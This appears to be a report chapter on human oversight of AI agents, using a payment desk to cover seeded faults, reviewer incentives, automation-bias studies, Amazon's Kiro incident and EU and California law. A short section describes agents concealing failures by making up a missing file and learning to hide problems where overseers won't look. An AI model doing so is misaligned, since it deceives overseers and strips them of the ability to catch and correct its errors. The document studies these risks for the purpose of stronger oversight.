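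Companies often prefer to measure oversight from records they already have, such as how long each review took and how often the reviewer overrode the agent. Both measures take little work to collect, and each can reveal some failures.

A very short review can prove that nobody read the documents. If an invoice takes 20 seconds to read and the reviewer approves it after three, the approval is worthless as a check. A long review is weaker evidence that someone did read them, because the reviewer may have been daydreaming or answering an email. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review time to see, for example, whether it falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that reviewers have become careless, since they may just have become faster with experience.

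Override rates have a similar problem. The skilled but fallible payment reviewer rejects about 2.7% of payments. Suppose this falls to 2.1% over six months, while the reviewer still wrongly rejects 2% of sound payments. The agent may have improved, so that only 0.2% of its payments are faulty instead of 1%. Or the agent may be no better, and the reviewer's detection rate may have fallen from 75% to about 17%. Both explanations produce the same override rate. Seeded faults can distinguish them, because if the agent had improved, the reviewer would still catch about three quarters of the planted faults.

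Records of which evidence people open may be more useful. The life-support experiment was small, but the students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had already been checking fewer readings while the aid was still working correctly. A payment company could likewise notice that a reviewer has stopped opening delivery records before this leads to a loss.

If reviewers enter their own judgement before seeing the agent's answer, the company can also measure how often they disagreed with the agent and then changed their answer, and, once the facts are known, whether they were right to change it. A reviewer who always switches to the agent's answer adds nothing, even if their first answers are excellent.

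### An inventory of measures

Mitchell and colleagues include these ideas in an inventory of ways to support human oversight of agents. The table applies the inventory's six categories to the payment desk.

| Category | Examples in the inventory | A version for the payment desk |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a judgement first, choosing when to see the AI's answer, targeted questions | Ask what confirms a new account number |
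| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone, batch review, automated checks | Search for duplicates before a person reviews anything |
| Behavioural monitoring | Review times, override rates, requests for evidence, planted faults, audits | Plant faults and re-check a sample of approved payments |
| Training and exercises | Unaided work, practice in evaluating AI output, noticing one's own fatigue | Practise on old cases in which the agent was wrong |
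| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Give a reviewer a break after they miss a planted fault |
| Role design | Relevant expertise, no personal benefit from approval, suitable incentives | Remove the bonus for paying every supplier by Friday |

Many of these measures don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. A scheduled break or an audit works even if the reviewer is too tired to notice their own fatigue. Training people to notice fatigue does depend on that judgement, so it would be unwise to rely on training alone.

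The inventory also includes tests for the agent. A company could delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent admits that it can't. An auditor could compare the agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. These tests matter because reviewers often rely on the agent's summary, and even an accurate reviewer will catch few errors if the summary is wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together, which seems reasonable, but they don't test the combination in their position paper, and some of the measures are new proposals. A company that adopted all six categories at once would struggle to tell which had helped, so it may be better to start by seeding faults and add the others one at a time.

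### Approvals as training data

Poor oversight can also change how agents behave. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer might approve a plan because its reasoning sounds fluent, even if an alert one might reject it. Training on such approvals can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer less careful, so the approvals become even less informative. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this can happen without any developer intending it.

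The strength of this effect depends on how much more often reviewers approve sound work than faulty work. That difference equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the skilled but fallible payment reviewer, it is 75% − 2%, or 73 percentage points. For Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, it was roughly 5% − 3%, or 2 points.

Suppose a smoother summary raises the approval rate by 10 points (an invented figure), whether or not the work is sound. Training on the skilled reviewer's approvals would then reward sound work about seven times as strongly as a smooth summary, while training on the tired testers' approvals would reward a smooth summary five times as strongly as sound work. A note that nobody has confirmed the supplier's new account would probably make reviewers hesitate, so training could teach the agent to leave such notes out.

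An agent might also learn which problems reviewers tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up a file they could not find. They warn that an agent that can predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide its problems there.

The feedback loop is a prediction, and it depends on developers training on approvals without checking them. The individual steps are plausible, since people prefer fluent and agreeable answers, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate the whole loop in a working agent. They propose comparing approvals with independent measures of oversight quality before training on them. At the payment desk, the developer could use what happened to each payment afterwards, such as whether the supplier complained, and ignore approvals from periods when reviewers missed most of the planted faults.

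### Surveillance, gaming and lost time

Measuring how well reviewers catch errors means monitoring them at work, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluations. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected images. In the European Union, screeners who score below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before returning to screening.

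At a small payment desk with one planted fault per person per day, individual scores are too unreliable for decisions about pay or dismissal for at least the first year. The company could instead use the group's results to judge the checkpoint, and show each reviewer their own misses privately so that they can learn from them. Reviewers would still be under surveillance, but this would limit what a manager could do with the results.

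Rewards and penalties also encourage people to improve their score without improving their work. A reviewer under pressure to catch planted faults can hold every slightly unusual payment, so the company has to count false alarms as well. If the company sets a minimum review time, reviewers can leave the page open while doing something else. A target for overrides would be worse, since the easiest way to meet it is to reject sound payments.

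The people who run the tests can distort them too. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes covert tests of screeners at American airports. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration normally ran them, but the agency hired a contractor to repeat the same kind of test at 40 airports. The results differed at most of these airports, and screeners generally did worse on the contractor's tests. Officials thought local tests were hard to keep secret, partly because it was difficult to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters began discussing the results with the airports more often.

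GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no data on projected images in fiscal year 2013. The agency blamed this partly on new X-ray machines that couldn't yet run the software and older ones that couldn't upload results automatically. A payment company should expect similar problems. Someone outside the group should choose the planted faults, and someone should check that the system is planting them.

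Unrealistic tests can also teach reviewers to spot planted faults instead of real ones, although airport screeners don't seem to rely much on visible flaws in the false threats. A reviewer who finds a planted fault in a payment may also stop looking and miss a real one. The airport procedure addresses this by having the screener check the bag again without the false threat.

If each planted payment takes ten minutes to prepare and about one minute to review, seeding four a day takes about 44 minutes, or roughly $30 at $40 an hour. The company would break even if seeding helped reviewers catch one more fault every ten working days and the average fault cost $300. Where payments are small, daily seeding may not be worthwhile, and seeding for one month a year might be enough to show whether the checkpoint catches anything.

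Requiring reviewers to enter their own judgement first takes much longer. If it raises the time per payment from 63 seconds to three minutes, reviewing 400 payments would take 20 hours instead of seven. Reviewing only the 100 riskiest this way would take five hours, which is less than the company spends now. The company could plant the same kinds of faults under both arrangements for a few months and keep the one under which reviewers catch more.

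## The overseer's authority, incentives and legal duties

A reviewer can catch every planted fault and still approve a real payment that looks suspicious on the last day of the month, when the supplier is waiting for its money and the previous false alarm annoyed everyone. Planted faults test only whether people recognise trouble, not what they do about it.

### What a hold costs the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer thinks a $20,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Holding a legitimate payment costs the company about $6.70 in staff time, and missing a fraud costs it $20,000. The company should therefore want a hold even if the chance of fraud is only 1 in 3,000.

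The reviewer faces different costs. Let q be the chance that the payment is faulty, b the personal cost of an unnecessary hold, P the personal cost of being blamed for a missed fault, and t the chance that anyone traces the fault back to the reviewer. A reviewer who considers only their own interests holds the payment when

q · t · P > (1 − q) · b

Suppose an unnecessary hold costs the reviewer the equivalent of $5 in irritation and lost bonus, blame for a missed fault costs them the equivalent of $100, and the company traces one missed fault in five. The expected cost to the reviewer of missing a fault is then $20, so they hold a payment only when q, the probability that it is faulty, exceeds 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%. They therefore approve the suspicious payment, and the company takes on an expected loss of $2,000.

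The company could lower the reviewer's threshold to about 2.4% either by making the penalty ten times as harsh or by cutting the burden of an unnecessary hold on the reviewer to a tenth. The second option is usually better, because people who fear punishment have a reason to hide faults they discover too late, and the company needs to know about those faults.

Output targets are one thing that discourages reviewers from holding payments. If the company expects 400 approvals a day and allows no time for queries, a ten-minute investigation uses up the time for nearly ten other reviews. The company could count an investigation as work done, or lower the day's target whenever the reviewer holds a payment.

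Some reviewers have good incentives but no authority. If a manager releases every held payment at five o'clock unless someone has proved fraud, the reviewer has given a warning and avoided blame, but the payment still goes out. A company can check for this problem by tracking how many held payments went out unchanged, who released them, and whether that person had new evidence.

### Making people answer for their decisions

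An obvious remedy is to hold reviewers accountable. Psychologists tested whether this would reduce how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce. In the first experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had 80 students run a simulated flight task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved performance across all 100 events, so removing it would have been a poor solution.

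*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, both of which depend on getting the decisions right. But a payment clerk who has to answer for paying every supplier by Friday has a reason to check less.

The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in highly automated cockpits and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance (*Automation Bias*). Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also focused on people who saw themselves as accountable.

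This correlation is of little use to an employer, because conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. The pilots may also have felt so responsible already that the experimenters' instructions added little. If so, accountability would help most where people feel that nobody will notice what they do, which describes the payment desk fairly well. This explanation fits Cymek's finding that individual feedback made partners check as much as people working alone. But nobody seems to have repeated the accountability experiments with people who approve an agent's actions.

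### Blame at Three Mile Island

Accountability is fair only if the person could have prevented the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh apply to overseers of agents. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a human operator in this role protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

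One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 am on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, but it jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes should have supplied more water, but someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

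The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Surrounded by alarms, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A later Associated Press story opened by describing operators who couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor, and mentioned only at the end that the control room's design made this hard. The presidential commission recommended better design for operators, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

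Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" generally refers to the operator and leaves out the people who designed the control room or ran the plant. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved money and cut corners.

The payment reviewer is in a similar position when a fraudster's account number matches the one in the supplier file. The approval log then records the reviewer's name beside the payment.

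Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong, and investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the story became public. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity.

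Some reviewers do deserve blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* associates negligence with following a machine's cue without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. By that standard, a reviewer who ignores a mismatch on the screen may be negligent, but one who had 63 seconds and would have needed to phone the warehouse is not, because the evidence wasn't readily accessible.

Vendors can also shift responsibility through what they tell customers. Passi and Singh argue that OpenAI cast the user as the safety mechanism when it announced an agent that could act on websites and assured users that "you're always in control". Their recommendations to organisations include providing access to the records needed to investigate an incident, arranging an independent review, and assigning oversight only to people with the time and authority to act on what they find.

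### Amazon adds a second person

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, changed its sign-off rules after a service interruption in December 2025 that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

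Amazon disputes that AI caused the interruption. It says the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that the error was a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) that could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. The company still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon called this "user error", which sounds like the pattern Elish describes. But the company also changed the system around the user, and its statement doesn't make clear who set up the role. Both accounts could be largely right. An engineer may have had overly broad permissions, and the agent may have inherited them in a process that didn't require review by a second person.

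A second reported change to sign-off rules is much less certain. In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement and that only one of the outages involved an AI tool. In that case, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

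A senior engineer might also have missed this error. Advice from an outdated wiki page can look sensible, and a reviewer with a long queue has little time to check when the page was last updated. Correcting the page, or limiting how far one change can spread, would help without depending on anyone's attention.

Oversight also depends on how much work reviewers have. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a reposted Financial Times article, employees said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked this closely. Such a target can send reviewers more AI-assisted changes. Unless the company also sets aside time to review them, mandatory peer review becomes a formality.

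### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on both the company that supplies a high-risk AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). High-risk fields include employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore count as high-risk, but one that handles supplier payments probably would not.

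The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and these must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The table applies the article's five requirements to a recruiter who oversees an agent that ranks applicants.

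| What the overseer must be able to do | What it might mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Know that the agent misreads CVs with unusual layouts |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that seeing the ranking first can sway their judgement |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 measures experience or similarity to past employees |
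| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Invite someone the agent ranked near the bottom |
| Interrupt the system safely | Stop the rejection emails before they go out |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer remains free to organise its own resources for this, so neither article sets a maximum number of cases per person or a minimum time per case. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but a recruiter with 400 applications a day has no legal figure to cite.

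The provision on automation bias is weaker than it may seem. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, but most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues only warned about their aid still overlooked its first miss. A provider might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual, but a regulator could reply that this doesn't make oversight effective, as Article 14 also requires.

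The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate verification is important because second checks in hospitals often turned out not to be independent. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

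### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

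The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delayed technical standards as one reason for its amendments. Those standards would show providers what counts as adequate oversight in practice. The amendments also soften a separate duty covering AI systems generally. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, and now have to take measures to support that literacy.

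In February 2026, Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at Oxford, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast episode *The Human Interface* that the international standards body ISO was also writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to completing it. A company preparing now has the text of the Act and general guidance, such as that from the EU's data protection supervisor, but no official test for its overseers.

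### Human involvement in California

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, finalised in 2025, set three requirements for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that use these systems for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply from January 2027.

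A recruiter who accepted 200 rankings without opening any of the applications would not meet California's definition, because it depends on what the person does in each decision. The European articles mostly concern what the provider and deployer must make possible, so California's rule against rubber-stamping is clearer, at least on paper.

In California, however, the definition determines whether a business has special duties to notify people and let them opt out. If its staff are sufficiently involved, the business is not legally using automated decision-making technology, so those duties don't apply. This gives the business a reason to claim human involvement whether or not it accomplishes anything. In Europe, adding a recruiter does not by itself exempt a high-risk system from the Act's other requirements.

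Tech Policy Press's *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the usual legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls. California's definition partly addresses this by requiring analysis, but an investigator could not confirm from review times alone that any analysis took place.

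### Whether to require human oversight at all

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The requirement then makes a faulty system look acceptable, since officials can point to the human who checks it. Agencies and vendors can also shift responsibility to that person.

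Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

Laux accepts much of the diagnosis. In the podcast he notes that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. He imagines an employer who gives an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to record that the person has been instructed. The employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work.

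Laux would therefore fix the mandates. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), he proposes designing oversight assuming that overseers may fail, with safeguards such as written justifications, limited terms and decisions by more than one person. He concedes in the podcast that testing every policy is slow and costly, while checklists are cheap and easy to use at scale. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators facing the same choice between testing and checklists.

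Green's and Laux's positions both depend on evidence that overseers catch errors. They differ most over what to do while that evidence is missing. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to assess claims, and nobody knows how many wrongful refusals its caseworkers catch. Green would not let the office start using the agent until it knew. Under a mandate of the kind Laux wants to improve, the office might start with trained caseworkers and correct the arrangement as test results came in.

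Green's rule seems better where a wrongful refusal could leave someone without rent money and the office can keep its existing process for a few more months. The rule is harder to defend where that process makes more mistakes than the agent. If caseworkers without the agent wrongly refuse 8% of claims, and the agent wrongly refuses 3% even when nobody catches its mistakes, waiting for proof of good oversight harms claimants. The office should then justify the agent by its error rate and give claimants a quick way to appeal. It should not tell them that a caseworker protects them from the agent's mistakes.
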